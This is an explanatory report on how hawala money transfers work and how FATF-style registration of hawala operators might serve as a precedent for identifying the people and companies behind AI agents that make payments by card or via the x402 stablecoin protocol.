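# Hawala Registration as a Precedent for Identifying Who Is Behind AI Agents That Move Money

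## How does hawala work, and how do AI agents pay?

Hawala is a way of sending money through brokers who trust one another to settle their debts later. A customer gives cash to a broker in one country, the broker messages a partner in another, and the partner pays the recipient from cash already on hand. Many of these brokers, called hawaladars or hawala operators, also run a grocery, travel agency or currency exchange. In Arabic banking the word means a transfer, according to El-Qorchi's *Hawala* (2002), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Traders once used such systems to avoid carrying gold on roads where bandits might steal it. Versions exist under other names, including hundi in India and fei-ch'ien in China. The main users today are migrant workers who send wages home.

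After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists could use hawala. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, asked countries to license or register hawala operators and require them to identify their customers. A similar problem has now appeared with AI agents, AI systems that choose and carry out actions with limited human involvement. Some of them make payments, and the person or company responsible can be hard to find.

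### One transfer from Dubai to Peshawar

Suppose a construction worker in Dubai wants to send 1,000 dirhams, roughly $270, to his wife in Peshawar. The figures are illustrative, but the steps follow the standard case in the World Bank and IMF's *Informal Funds Transfer Systems* (2003), which drew on visits to six countries.

The worker takes the cash to a hawala operator who also sells mobile phones. The operator charges 2 percent, which leaves 980 dirhams, and offers 75 rupees to the dirham, so the family will receive 73,500 rupees. He gives the worker a code, which the worker passes on to his wife. The operator then texts his partner in Peshawar the wife's name, her telephone number, the amount and the code. That afternoon she gives the code at the partner's shop and collects the money, without any cash having crossed a border.

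The couple's transfer is complete, but the Dubai operator still holds their 1,000 dirhams. He keeps 20 as his fee and owes 980 to his partner, who has paid out the same value in rupees, 73,500. As the World Bank and IMF put it, the operator who paid out has in effect made a loan to the operator who took the money in. The partner therefore needs a stock of rupees beforehand and some confidence that the Dubai operator will repay the debt.

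Operators tell each other little about their customers. According to FATF's *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in Money Laundering* (2013), a study that drew on a survey of 33 countries, the message usually carries the recipient's name and contact number and perhaps a reference code, which is all the partner needs in order to pay the right person. In the Dubai example, knowledge of the transfer would be spread roughly like this:

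| Party | Knows | Need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The Dubai operator, the recipient, the amount, the code | Who the Peshawar partner is, how the operators settle |
| Dubai operator | The worker by sight and often by name, the recipient's name and number | Where the worker's cash came from |
| Peshawar partner | The recipient's name and number, the amount, the code | Who the worker is |
| Wife | The sender, the amount, the code | How the operators settle |
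| Bank that later carries a settlement payment | The two operators and a lump sum | The worker, the wife, the single transfer |

### How the two operators settle

Operators rarely settle one transfer at a time. Suppose 100 workers each send the same amount in a month, so that the Dubai operator owes the Peshawar partner 98,000 dirhams. Transfers in the opposite direction cancel some of this debt. For example, a family in Peshawar may have a son at college in Dubai. They give rupees to the Peshawar partner, and the Dubai operator pays the son in dirhams. If such payments come to 18,000 dirhams, the debt falls to 80,000.

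Transfers in the opposite direction seldom clear the whole balance on a route like this one. The World Bank and IMF observed that the Gulf states, with their large migrant workforces, send far more money than they receive, and that the reverse is true of South Asia. The operators need another way to move the remaining 80,000 dirhams.

Operators commonly settle debts to each other through trade. The Dubai operator ships telephones worth 200,000 dirhams but invoices his partner for only 120,000. The partner pays the invoice, sells the telephones at their full value and keeps the difference of 80,000 dirhams, which is the amount he was owed. *The Hawala Alternative Remittance System and its Role in Money Laundering*, a tutorial for investigators that Jost and Sandhu wrote for the US Treasury and Interpol, described this use of false invoices as very common among operators with import and export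 businesses. Operators can also send goods openly in place of money or send a courier with cash, and many use a bank. Swedish authorities told FATF that operators there typically cleared their accounts once a month and wired the difference abroad as a lump sum.

A debt can also pass to a third operator. In an example from FATF's study, an operator in the United States owes money to one in India, and an operator in Somalia owes money to the US operator. When a customer in India wants to send money to Somalia, the Somali operator pays the recipient, and all the debts cancel. Some operators have recently begun to settle in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. FATF (2026) groups this practice with encrypted messaging and purpose-built apps as "digital hawala".

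Whatever the method, the worker's 1,000 dirhams become part of a net figure. An investigator with access to every bank account involved might find one payment of 80,000 dirhams between two shopkeepers, but couldn't tell from it that a hundred workers or a student's fees were involved.

### What records remain, and why people use the service

Sources disagree about how much hawala operators record. In 2000, Jost and Sandhu thought that operators rarely recorded individual transfers and mainly tracked what they owed one another. The World Bank and IMF added that an operator could destroy customer details and codes once the money had arrived. By 2013, FATF was calling the idea of "paperless" operators outdated, because investigators kept finding detailed ledgers, on paper or on computers. Operators need such records because their margins are thin and they have to know who has paid.

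Both accounts can be true. An operator needs the running balance for as long as the partnership lasts, but needs the customer's details only until delivery. Even a careful ledger may contain nicknames or false names, and FATF found that most unregulated operators kept their records in a form that police could not easily use. Lack of access to reliable records was a bigger problem for authorities than a lack of records.

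People usually explain hawala's popularity by its price. Jost and Sandhu gave the example, using exchange rates now long out of date, of a taxi driver in New York who wants to send $5,000 to his brother in Karachi. A bank offers 31 rupees to the dollar and charges $25 for a draft, so the brother would get 154,225 rupees. A hawala operator offers 37 rupees and keeps one rupee per dollar, so the brother gets 180,000, about 17 percent more. The whole saving came from ignoring Pakistan's official exchange rate. At the bank's rate of 31, the same operator would have delivered only 150,000 rupees, less than the bank. In FATF's survey, some countries reported that operators charged 25 to 50 percent of what a bank would, but FATF counted "always cheaper" among the myths about hawala because the advantage holds only on particular routes.

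People also use hawala for its speed and reach. The World Bank and IMF put the usual time for a transfer between major cities at 6 to 12 hours, while a bank might take days. Operators also deliver to villages without a bank branch and to countries at war. In 2003, Afghanistan had six licensed banks, none of which could send a transfer. Hawala also serves people whom banks turn away. The taxi driver, for example, would have struggled to open an account because his visa had expired.

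Hawala also relies on trust, which FATF prefers to call reputation. An operator who fails to deliver soon loses his customers, and he usually lives among them. El-Qorchi reported that some operators had the family paid before the worker handed over any cash. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Overview of Hawala activity* (2021), guidance for the country's licensed financial institutions, describes operators as known and visible in the communities they serve. So an operator can often say who a customer is, even when no document records it. The same guidance warns that almost all operators eventually try to move money through a licensed institution, so the authorities can also look for information there.

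### Three ways an AI agent can pay

A payment by an AI agent involves a principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent pays, and an operator, the person or company that runs the agent. The principal and operator may be the same. The payment may also pass through a gatekeeper, a regulated business such as a bank, card network, exchange or stablecoin issuer.

For example, a small travel company might use an AI assistant run by a software firm. The travel company is the principal and the software firm is the operator. While planning tours, the assistant needs 1,000 weather look-ups from a data seller that charges one cent each, or $10 in total.

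The assistant could pay with the travel company's card. The company enters its card once, and the card network issues a token, a substitute card number that works only within certain limits. The assistant gives the token to the data seller, the company's bank approves a $10 charge for a bundle of look-ups, and the charge appears on the company's statement. The bank and the card network are gatekeepers here, and the bank checked the company's identity when the company opened its account. A payment straight from the company's bank account would rely on the same check.

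Card payments suit the bundle better than they suit single look-ups. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payments, points out that a card network has to authorise every purchase separately, which makes frequent tiny payments impractical. Card companies are pressing ahead with agent payments for ordinary shopping. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the cards consumers have already chosen (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double in the coming months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

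For one-cent payments, developers have turned to stablecoins and to x402, an open protocol that began at Coinbase and Cloudflare and went live in May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. It works as part of an ordinary web request:

1. The assistant asks the data seller's server for a forecast.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address to pay.
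3. The assistant repeats its request and attaches a digitally signed permission to take one cent from a wallet.
4. A facilitator, a business that relays such payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The server sends the forecast.

Nobody at the travel company sees a checkout page or presses a button. What the authorities could learn about the payment depends largely on who holds the wallet's secret key, because that key produces the payment's signature.

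In a hosted wallet, a company keeps the key for its customer. The travel company opens an account with the wallet company and deposits $10 in stablecoins. The assistant requests a signature for each look-up, and the wallet company checks the request against a spending limit before it signs. The wallet company's files can connect the payment to a customer. But if the software firm opened the account and runs the assistant for hundreds of clients, those files may name only the software firm. The blockchain doesn't show which client is behind a payment either. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that such platforms usually fund many agents' wallets from a single treasury, so an outsider sees many wallets funded from the same source.

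Control over the key can also change a company's legal position. In the law firm Fenwick's overview *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues expect US regulators to look harder at a platform that holds keys, pools customers' money or can halt a payment than at a tool that only carries out its user's orders.

With an unhosted wallet, there is no account. The software firm's server generates a key, somebody sends $10 in stablecoins to the matching address, and the assistant signs all 1,000 permissions itself. The principal and the operator are the same as before, but the payment can go through without any business on its path learning their names. The facilitator relays a valid signature. The stablecoin's issuer backs the tokens, but most holders never open an account with it. An exchange may know who first bought the tokens, but the buyer could have passed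 them through several wallets since. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts this with banking, where software cannot become a counterparty until somebody has gone through account opening and identity checks.

Each one-cent payment from an unhosted wallet creates a public entry with a time, an amount and two addresses, but no name. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), the entry looks like any other authorised transfer of USDC, the dollar stablecoin that x402 payments generally use. This is almost the reverse of the Dubai transfer, where an outsider could see next to nothing but the man behind the counter probably knew his customer. Even the facilitators are hard to list. Ling and colleagues found no authoritative register of them and had to combine two privately kept lists, which yielded 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity.

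### Why authorities ask who is behind a payment

A payment record without a name is of limited use for tracing the proceeds of a crime, enforcing sanctions or finding out who paid for an attack. The World Bank and IMF illustrated the problem with an invented case in which one conspirator gives a hawala operator $1,000 and an accomplice in another country collects the equivalent from a second operator. Neither operator knows the purpose, no institution has a record of the transfer, and the only technical trace is a telephone call or a fax. The US Treasury's page *What is Hawala?* says that efficiency, anonymity and the lack of a paper trail attract honest customers and criminals alike, so the authorities cannot pick out the criminals by their choice of service.

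Their main answer is customer identification, the duty of a business to learn and verify who its customer is. Banks call it know-your-customer, or KYC, and it is part of a wider set of checks called customer due diligence. Since a customer can act as a front, the checks extend to the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom a transaction is made. If the worker in Dubai were sending money for a foreman, the worker would be the customer and the foreman the beneficial owner. If the travel company opened the hosted wallet, the company would be the customer, whoever controls the company would be the beneficial owner, and the assistant would be neither. In Gong's account, the legal principal remains a person or an institution even when software carries out every step.

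Agents still move small sums, and much of the apparent activity is not trade. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. At least 54 percent of that value was artificial, because wallets were paying themselves or moving money around closed groups. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name. Independent trade was worth between that amount and about $20.3 million.

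Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, counted $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments and other suspect flows, $25.6 million remained, and only 0.6 to 7.5 percent of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of AI agents. Hodge acknowledges that his tests may undercount agent payments because they classify a wallet that keeps paying the same price as a simple script. They would misclassify the travel company's assistant, with its thousand identical one-cent payments, for this reason. Neither count includes card purchases, which do not appear on a blockchain.

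Hawala moves far more money than AI agents do. The Treasury's page put the total at tens of billions of dollars at a minimum, and cited Pakistani officials' estimate that more than $7 billion a year entered Pakistan alone. Governments began to register hawala operators when the trade was centuries old and had millions of customers, but with AI agents they would be starting while the practice is still new.

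Could FATF's approach to hawala identify the people and companies behind AI agents that move money? The comparison is largely an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. When FATF returned to hawala in September 2026, its announcement mentioned AI only as a tool that hawala networks have begun to use, and did not compare hawala operators to AI agents that make payments.

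## What were hawala operators required to do?

FATF's rules require hawala operators to register their businesses, identify their customers, keep records and report transfers that look criminal. Operators who don't register can face a fine or prison. FATF first set out these duties in October 2001 in response to the attacks of 11 September, although the hijackers had received most of their money through ordinary banks, cash and cards.

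### From the 2001 attacks to Recommendation 14

The 9/11 plot cost al Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff report for the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks. About $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' US bank accounts. The report's *Appendix A* lists three main ways the money arrived, none of them hawala: wire transfers from abroad, cash and traveller's cheques that the hijackers carried in, and cards that drew on foreign accounts. The staff could not establish where al Qaeda had obtained the money, so they could not rule out an earlier hawala transfer.

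Most of the wire transfers came from one man in Dubai, Ali Abdul Aziz Ali. He sent the first, of $5,000 in April 2000, through an exchange house that required identification. It copied his work ID and recorded his mobile number and work address. He sent the remaining $114,500, mostly under aliases, through a second exchange house that did not ask for identification. Neither business stopped a transfer, but after the attacks the first exchange house's copy of his ID helped the FBI identify Ali and his later aliases. He had also left enough personal details at the second for the FBI to connect the aliases to him.

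Governments still had grounds to worry about hawala. Roth and colleagues found that al Qaeda itself used banks less after Osama bin Laden moved to Afghanistan in 1996, and preferred informal money movers and cash couriers. They also found that a US effort to regulate money remitters had stalled before the September 11 attacks because of bureaucratic inertia and a general dislike of new regulation. In 1994, Congress had ordered such businesses to register, but the Treasury's first deadline was 31 December 2001.

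FATF, which the G7 countries had founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, moved faster. It had published 40 recommendations in 1990, and on 31 October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks, it added eight special recommendations on terrorist financing. The sixth covered "alternative remittance", a term for hawala and similar services. It had three parts, according to an archived US Treasury page, *Hawala & Alternative Remittance Systems*. Countries should license or register anyone who transmits money or value, including through informal networks. They should apply to these businesses four of FATF's existing recommendations for financial institutions, which covered identifying customers, finding out for whom a customer was really acting, keeping records and reporting suspicions. They should also be able to punish businesses that fail to register or follow the rules.

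FATF cannot make law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2014) explains that FATF relies on countries reviewing one another, on public lists of those that fall short, and on the threat of suspending a member. In 2013, for example, FATF threatened to suspend Turkey unless it did more to criminalize terrorist financing, and Turkey did enough to avoid suspension. The UN Security Council had also urged all UN member states in 2005 to implement FATF's recommendations.

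In 2012 FATF merged the special recommendations into the main 40, and the rule on alternative remittance became Recommendation 14. It applies to every "money or value transfer service", so the same standard covers a hawala operator with one shop and a multinational remittance company. Countries must license or register these businesses, monitor them, and look for and punish those that operate without permission. A bank that already has a licence to transfer money does not need a second one. The official page for the recommendations (FATF, 2012) lists many amendments between 2013 and February 2025, but none to Recommendation 14.

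### The duties of an operator

Registration and licensing differ mainly in how much an operator must prove before he can start. To register, he tells the authorities that his business exists and supplies the information they ask for, whereas to license him they examine him first and may impose conditions on where he operates or how he checks customers. Of the 15 countries where hawala was legal in FATF's 2013 survey, seven used licensing, five used registration and three used both. Sweden, for instance, considered turnover and other factors when deciding whether an operator needed only to register.

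Registration is cheaper and should attract more small operators. But the authorities know less about an operator when he enters the market, so they need to supervise him more closely afterwards. The survey found no clear evidence that either system was better at bringing operators into the regulated market.

Once registered, the operator has to identify its customers. Under FATF's Recommendation 10, a financial business must do so when it begins a lasting relationship with a customer, when it suspects a crime, or when it doubts what the customer told it earlier. For occasional customers, the general threshold is $15,000 or €15,000. FATF cut the threshold for transfers from $3,000 to $1,000 in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service. Below that amount, a country may let the operator record the names of the sender and recipient without checking them, unless something looks suspicious.

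If a construction worker in Dubai made a single transfer of 1,000 dirhams, about $270, to his wife in Peshawar, FATF's minimum standard would require the operator to have both names and a reference number, but not to see the worker's passport. If the worker sent 4,000 dirhams, about $1,090, the operator would have to verify his identity. The operator might also have to do so for the smaller sum if the worker came every month, since regular visits can amount to a lasting relationship. Whenever the operator verified the worker's identity, he would also have to identify any beneficial owner.

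The threshold is a compromise, because a lower one would give investigators more verified names but exclude migrants without papers, who are among the people most likely to use hawala. FATF gave more weight to this exclusion in February 2025, when it changed its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. In June 2025, it also revised Recommendation 16, which governs the information that must accompany a payment, and countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

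Operators must also keep records of their transfers. FATF's standard is five years, long enough for police to reconstruct a transfer well after the money has arrived. This was a change for hawala operators, who otherwise had little reason to keep a customer's details after delivery. An operator who suspects that money comes from a crime or will pay for terrorism must report it to the country's financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports and passes useful ones to the police. He must not warn the customer. If the worker in Dubai earned 2,000 dirhams a month and suddenly brought in 30,000, the operator would have a reason to ask questions and perhaps to file a report.

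Most countries that allow hawala have adopted these duties, at least on paper. In FATF's survey, 14 such countries described what they required. All 14 required customer checks, and 13 required reports of suspicious transactions. Twelve required operators to keep records for at least five years and to train their staff. Eleven required a compliance officer and a programme of internal controls, which may be difficult for a shopkeeper who sends money as a sideline to selling phones.

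Operating without registration carries separate penalties. Of 22 countries that gave FATF details in 2013, 77 percent could imprison an unauthorised operator and 73 percent could impose a criminal fine, although few had used these powers. Only 59 percent had administrative penalties, such as fines that a regulator can impose without a trial. FATF's 2026 report on hawala found that providing hawala services without a licence was a criminal offence in most countries, according to FinTech Global's *FATF exposes hawala networks fuelling money laundering*.

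### How the rule treats payout agents

Many money transfer businesses deliver money through other people's shops. FATF defines an agent as a person or company that provides the transfer service on behalf of such a business, under a contract or at its direction. A large remittance company may have thousands of these agents, and many earn most of their income from selling groceries or petrol. Fully supervising each one would take more inspectors than most countries have.

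Recommendation 14 therefore gives countries a choice. Suppose a licensed business in Dubai pays out through 40 grocers in Peshawar. Countries can require each grocer to register with the authorities or obtain a licence. Or they can require the business to keep an up-to-date list of all 40 that the authorities in both the UAE and Pakistan can consult, in which case the grocers on the list don't need to register themselves.

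Whichever option a country chooses, the business in Dubai must also include the grocers in its compliance programme and monitor whether they follow it. Including them would normally mean teaching them whom to identify, what to record and when to report a suspicion. If a grocer pays out thousands of dollars without checking identification, the business is supposed to notice and either correct him or drop him. The authorities can then concentrate on one business and hold it responsible for supervising the grocers.

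The first option was more common in 2013. Of the eight countries that gave FATF details about payout agents, seven required the agents to register and one required them to have a licence.

The partner in Peshawar is harder to classify because he has his own customers, keeps his own stock of rupees and sometimes takes in money for the Dubai operator to pay out. He looks more like a second money transfer business than a payout agent, and such a business would need its own registration in Pakistan. If he has none, the Dubai operator may be sending money to an unregistered partner without breaking any rule at home. Only eight of the 21 countries that answered FATF's question required money transfer businesses to deal solely with registered or licensed partners in the recipient's country. FATF warned that this gap might be a critical vulnerability.

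### A certificate in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has a 2019 regulation specifically for hawala, which requires anyone who provides the service there to hold a Hawala Provider Certificate from the central bank (CBUAE). Companies can register, and so can individuals with a valid residence visa, so a foreign shopkeeper can register in his own name. The central bank presents the system partly as a way to bring people without bank accounts into regulated finance.

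The certificate allows a registered operator to send personal remittances and make transfers that support trade, but not to take deposits, exchange currencies, make loans or deal in crypto assets. He must also run the business personally. In particular, he may not carry out transfers for another hawala operator in the UAE, a practice known as nesting. Without this ban, several unregistered operators could send their customers' money through one certificate holder, and the central bank would see only his name.

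The operator may use payout agents abroad, and CBUAE can examine his business, his agents and his customers. It defines an agent as anyone outside the country who carries out the activity on the operator's behalf, so its oversight partly covers the partner in Peshawar.

Registered operators must also collect and report information under the UAE's general anti-money-laundering rules. The 2019 version required financial institutions to identify any customer who made an occasional transfer of 3,500 dirhams (about $950) or more, keep records for at least five years, and report suspicions to the financial intelligence unit. CBUAE treats some practices as riskier because they help customers stay anonymous. These include taking orders by text message or telephone, accepting cash, and letting a third party place an order for the sender. All three are normal in hawala, so operators cannot readily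 avoid them and have to rely on customer checks.

The central bank can fine operators who break the rules or take other action against them. It lets small operators show that they meet the purpose of a rule without following every detail.

### Registration and a federal crime in the United States

The United States treats hawala operators as money transmitters, like any other business that moves money for customers. They must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit. There is no minimum size, so a shopkeeper who sends a few hundred dollars a week for his neighbours must register too. Almost every state also requires a licence. According to FATF, the tax authority inspects the businesses on FinCEN's behalf.

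In the United States, a payout agent that only acts for a registered business does not have to register itself, but the business must keep a list of its agents and give it to the authorities on request. US rules have long required money transmitters to verify a customer's identity for transfers of $3,000 or more, three times FATF's threshold.

The federal offence of running an unlicensed money transmitting business backs up these duties. It carries up to five years in prison and applies to anyone who knowingly conducts, manages or owns all or part of such a business. Congress broadened it in the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October 2001, five days before FATF issued its special recommendations. A business now counts as unlicensed if any one of three conditions is met:

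1. It has no state licence in a state that makes this a crime. The defendant doesn't need to have known that he required a licence.
2. It has not registered with the federal government.
3. It moves money that the defendant knows to be the proceeds of crime, or that is intended to support a crime.

Only the third condition has anything to do with where the money came from or what it was for.

FATF's 2013 study includes a case that shows the effect. From January to May 2010, Mohammad Younis of Long Island helped run a hawala service between the United States and Pakistan without a state or federal licence. On 10 April, on instructions from a partner in Pakistan, he gave thousands of dollars in cash to each of two customers, who had travelled from Connecticut and New Jersey. One was Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square three weeks later. Associates of the Pakistani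 Taliban had arranged the payment, and Shahzad admitted that it had funded his preparations.

Like the partner in Peshawar who pays out to a stranger with the right code, Younis did not know what either man would do with the money. A charge of financing terrorism would have required proof that he knew more. Prosecutors instead charged him with operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, and he pleaded guilty to that one count in August 2011.

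Another case in the study shows that proving what an operator knew can take a lot of work. Saifullah Ranjha ran a remittance business in Washington. Between 2003 and 2007, an informant posing as a drug trafficker who also helped al Qaeda gave Ranjha and his associates $2.2 million of government money to send abroad. It took 21 transfers to show that Ranjha believed he was moving criminal funds. He was sentenced to 110 months for conspiring to launder money and for concealing terrorist financing. Against Younis, prosecutors had to show only that he had knowingly helped to run a money transfer business that lacked the required permission.

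One can object that this offence punishes an operator for a missing form, since Younis had done what many honest operators do every day and was not to blame for his customer's plans. The argument for the offence is that operators can almost always say, often truthfully, that they did not know a payment's purpose. If ignorance were a complete defence, an operator would do best to ask no questions and keep no records. The offence gives him a reason to register before anything goes wrong.

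Registration alone would not have stopped the payment to Shahzad, because a licensed operator could have handed him the cash without committing this offence. But for a payment of $3,000 or more, that operator would have had to check Shahzad's identity and keep a record of it. The record would have given investigators a name connected to the partner in Pakistan.

### Prohibition in India

Some countries give hawala operators no way to register. In FATF's survey, 18 of 33 countries treated hawala as illegal, including 12 of the 16 developing countries. Some of them said they lacked the capacity to supervise it. Fewer than 18 ban the service itself, because in some of them "hawala" means illegal money transfer, and a business that does the same work can get a licence under another name. Others of the 18 allow only traditional institutions such as banks to send remittances.

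India prohibits hawala through its controls on foreign exchange. Under the Foreign Exchange Management Act of 1999, payments to and from people abroad must go through an authorised person, such as a bank or a licensed dealer. The law also covers a resident of India who receives a payment on behalf of somebody abroad when no matching sum has entered the country, which is close to a definition of hawala. The penalty can reach three times the amount involved. A migrant's family can still receive money lawfully through a bank or an approved partner of a foreign remittance company.

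A ban on hawala simplifies the law, since nobody has to check whether a particular operator has registered. But operators then have no duty to identify their customers, because they have no lawful business to which such a duty could apply, and any careful records they keep would only be evidence against them.

A 2011 case from India illustrates the result, though FATF did not name the other countries or the group involved. A terrorist leader in one country sent money to an agent in a second, where hawala was apparently legal. An operator there gave the agent the serial number of a banknote and the phone number of a man in India. The group's contact in Delhi called the number, arranged a meeting and quoted the serial number to collect the cash. He never learned who had paid him, because the operator in India wore a scooter helmet when he delivered the money. Indian authorities caught two operators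 and two recipients and recovered about 2 million rupees, or $32,000.

In Dubai, customers choose an operator partly because they know him. The operator in Delhi had good reason to hide his face even from the person he was paying. India's ban also applied only within the country, and the money had entered the network in a country that allowed hawala.

The three systems would leave different traces of the same transfer:

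| | UAE | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where officials can find the operator's name | Central bank register | Federal registration and state licence | Nowhere, unless police identify him |
| Where they can find a verified customer | Operator's records, for occasional transfers from 3,500 dirhams under the 2019 rules | Operator's records, for transfers from $3,000 | At best, a private ledger |
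| Main legal threat to a hawala operator | Sanctions from the central bank | Up to five years in prison for operating unlicensed | A penalty of up to three times the sum involved |

The first two columns assume that the operator has registered and follows the rules.

### What the rules take for granted

FATF's approach depends on four facts about hawala operators, all of which matter for the comparison with AI agents. In 2001, these facts were so obvious that the rules hardly needed to mention them.

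- **The operator is a person or company that somebody can name.** A register is a list of names, and a prosecutor needs a defendant. The UAE gives its certificate to a company or to an individual with a residence visa, both of which the state can already identify. Even an operator who hides his name has one for the police to discover.

- **He has a place of business.** Customers have to find him, so inspectors and police usually can as well. His location also settles which country should register him. The rule on payout agents relies on the same fact when it requires a list that is open to the authorities wherever the business and its agents operate.

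- **He moves money for other people.** The US offence covers those who transfer funds "on behalf of the public". A worker who carries his own wages home does not have to register, and there would be no customer for him to identify. The duties make sense because the operator stands between the authorities and somebody they want to know about.

- **He has something to lose.** This may be a certificate, a shop, his savings, his freedom or the trust of his neighbours. The potential loss can be far larger than his fee. In another US case in FATF's study, two relatives ran an unlicensed transfer business from an ice cream shop in Brooklyn. About $22.2 million passed into the shop's account between 1996 and 2003. The court sent both men to prison and ordered each to forfeit $22.4 million, slightly more than all the money that customers and feeder accounts had paid in.

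## Did registering hawala operators work?

Registration worked in part. Hundreds of hawala operators have registered, licensed operators say they collect more information about customers than unlicensed ones do, and prosecutors have won convictions against people simply for operating without permission. But in most countries that allowed hawala, few operators had registered by 2013, and nobody has measured whether the policy reduced money laundering or terrorist financing.

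The evidence is weaker on the more important questions. A government can count its registered operators, but it is harder to find out what they ask their customers, and harder still to estimate how much crime there would have been without the rules.

### How many operators registered

The widest count comes from FATF's 2013 study. Its team sent 47 questions to FATF's members in September 2012 and a shorter version to countries in the Asia/Pacific Group, a regional partner body. The team received replies from officials in 15 countries that allowed hawala and 18 that treated it as illegal. The answers show what governments knew or believed, which may differ from what operators did.

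Of the ten officials who answered the question in countries that allowed hawala, eight said legalisation had helped bring remittances into the regulated market. But only seven countries could give an exact number of registered or licensed operators, and those numbers ranged from 4 to 26. One country reported more than 1,000 businesses, but in a broader category that covered any informal network for moving value. FATF noted that the low counts seemed to contradict the officials' optimism, and thought it very likely that unregistered operators were still in business.

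The counts may understate how well registration worked, because most countries that allowed hawala gave operators the same kind of licence as other money transfer businesses. An official asked for the number of hawala operators could easily have missed a grocer registered as an ordinary remittance shop.

A bigger problem is that hardly anyone knows how many operators there are in total. Of 21 countries that answered a question about unregulated operators, 13 said they had some but could not estimate how many. The others gave figures from 25 to several hundred, or guessed that such operators handled between 10 and 50 percent of remittances. These estimates came largely from criminal investigations and were probably too low. If a country has 26 registered operators and 25 unregistered ones, registration has reached about half of the operators, but if there are 400 unregistered ones, it has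 reached 6 percent.

The UAE has reported a much higher number. A central bank official said at a bankers' lunch in Dubai that 272 operators had applied and 220 were on the register by 26 April, according to Khaleej Times' *Regulator launches clear guidance for virtual asset service providers*. The official apparently spoke before the UAE's 2019 regulation on hawala. In November 2020, the central bank told operators to register by 2 December or face penalties, according to *Hawala operators in the UAE must register before December 2* (Mansoor, 2020).

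The central bank has also punished operators on its list. In November 2021 it fined six of them a total of 350,000 dirhams for being late to join the online system for reporting suspicions, according to Dubai Gazette's *Hawala Money Laundering* (2021). Five paid the standard 50,000 dirhams, and the sixth paid double for a repeat violation. An operator who earns 2 percent on each transfer would have to handle 2.5 million dirhams in transfers to earn 50,000 dirhams. The bank could fine these six because it knew who they were, but we can't tell from the fines how many operators never applied.

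For *The Hawala System* (2023), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) interviewed 113 operators in 18 countries, most of which regulated hawala. Forty-three percent said they had a licence. Where the law required a licence, 25 percent of operators said they worked without one and 31 percent preferred not to answer.

Petterchak's *In Defence of Hawala*, a legal article about US regulation, is much gloomier and puts the unregistered share of the hawala industry at about 83 percent. Neither percentage is firm. UNODC could interview only operators who were willing to talk, and they may have been more law-abiding than the rest. Petterchak's figure requires an estimate of the whole industry, and most governments told FATF they could not provide one even for their own country.

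### Do licensed operators know more about their customers?

UNODC interviewed both licensed and unlicensed operators and found that the licensed ones collected more personal information and required identity documents, while the unlicensed ones needed only a name and a contact number. Investigators might later find a copy of the Dubai worker's passport if he used a licensed operator, but only a first name and a prepaid phone number if he used an unlicensed one.

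Petterchak writes that licensed hawala businesses in the Gulf and the United States follow standard accounting practices, while most unlicensed operators keep ledgers in a private shorthand that rarely identifies customers, and some rely on memory.

The licence may not have caused these differences. Operators who already asked customers for documents would find it easier to apply for a licence. Licensed operators may also be concentrated in countries where more customers have documents. And UNODC relied on operators' descriptions of their own conduct, which licensed operators have reason to present favourably because they could lose their licences.

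An operator can also know a customer's name without checking where the money came from. The 113 operators did not commonly ask about the source of the money or the reason for a transfer. UNODC's *We don't ask questions* quotes an operator from Somalia who used those words. More than half of the operators had never refused a transfer, even when they had doubts. Some said they could not turn away customers connected with organised crime, because they feared the consequences. Only 36 percent said they reported to a central bank or another authority. UNODC published these answers only for the whole group, so it is unclear whether licensed operators were more careful.

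Operators can also falsify their records. FATF warned in 2013 that a criminal operator who also runs a travel agency has easy access to customers' identity documents. He can use them to list those customers as the senders of money that came from drug sales. An inspector would see a complete file for each transfer, including a real passport, but the person named would know nothing about the transfer.

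### Why the 2026 crime figures do not settle the question

On 3 September 2026, FATF published a second large study of hawala, underground banking and similar services. It found that criminal misuse of these services was "a widespread global phenomenon" and growing, according to Reuters' *Misuse of informal money-transfer networks is growing worldwide, global watchdog says* (2026). The study drew on evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions. *New FATF Report Flags Underground Banking, 'Digital Hawala' and Other Similar Services* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that 46 of them answered the study's two questionnaires.

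Nearly 90 percent of responding jurisdictions said that such services existed on their territory, according to Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes 'money laundering as a service'* (2026). More than 80 percent named them among the main channels for professional money laundering, in which specialists launder other criminals' money for a fee. One network in the Netherlands handled about €500 million in criminal proceeds in eight months, largely for drug traffickers. Rizwan adds that operators charged 0.5 to 5 percent, depending on the risk, with higher fees for money they suspected was criminal.

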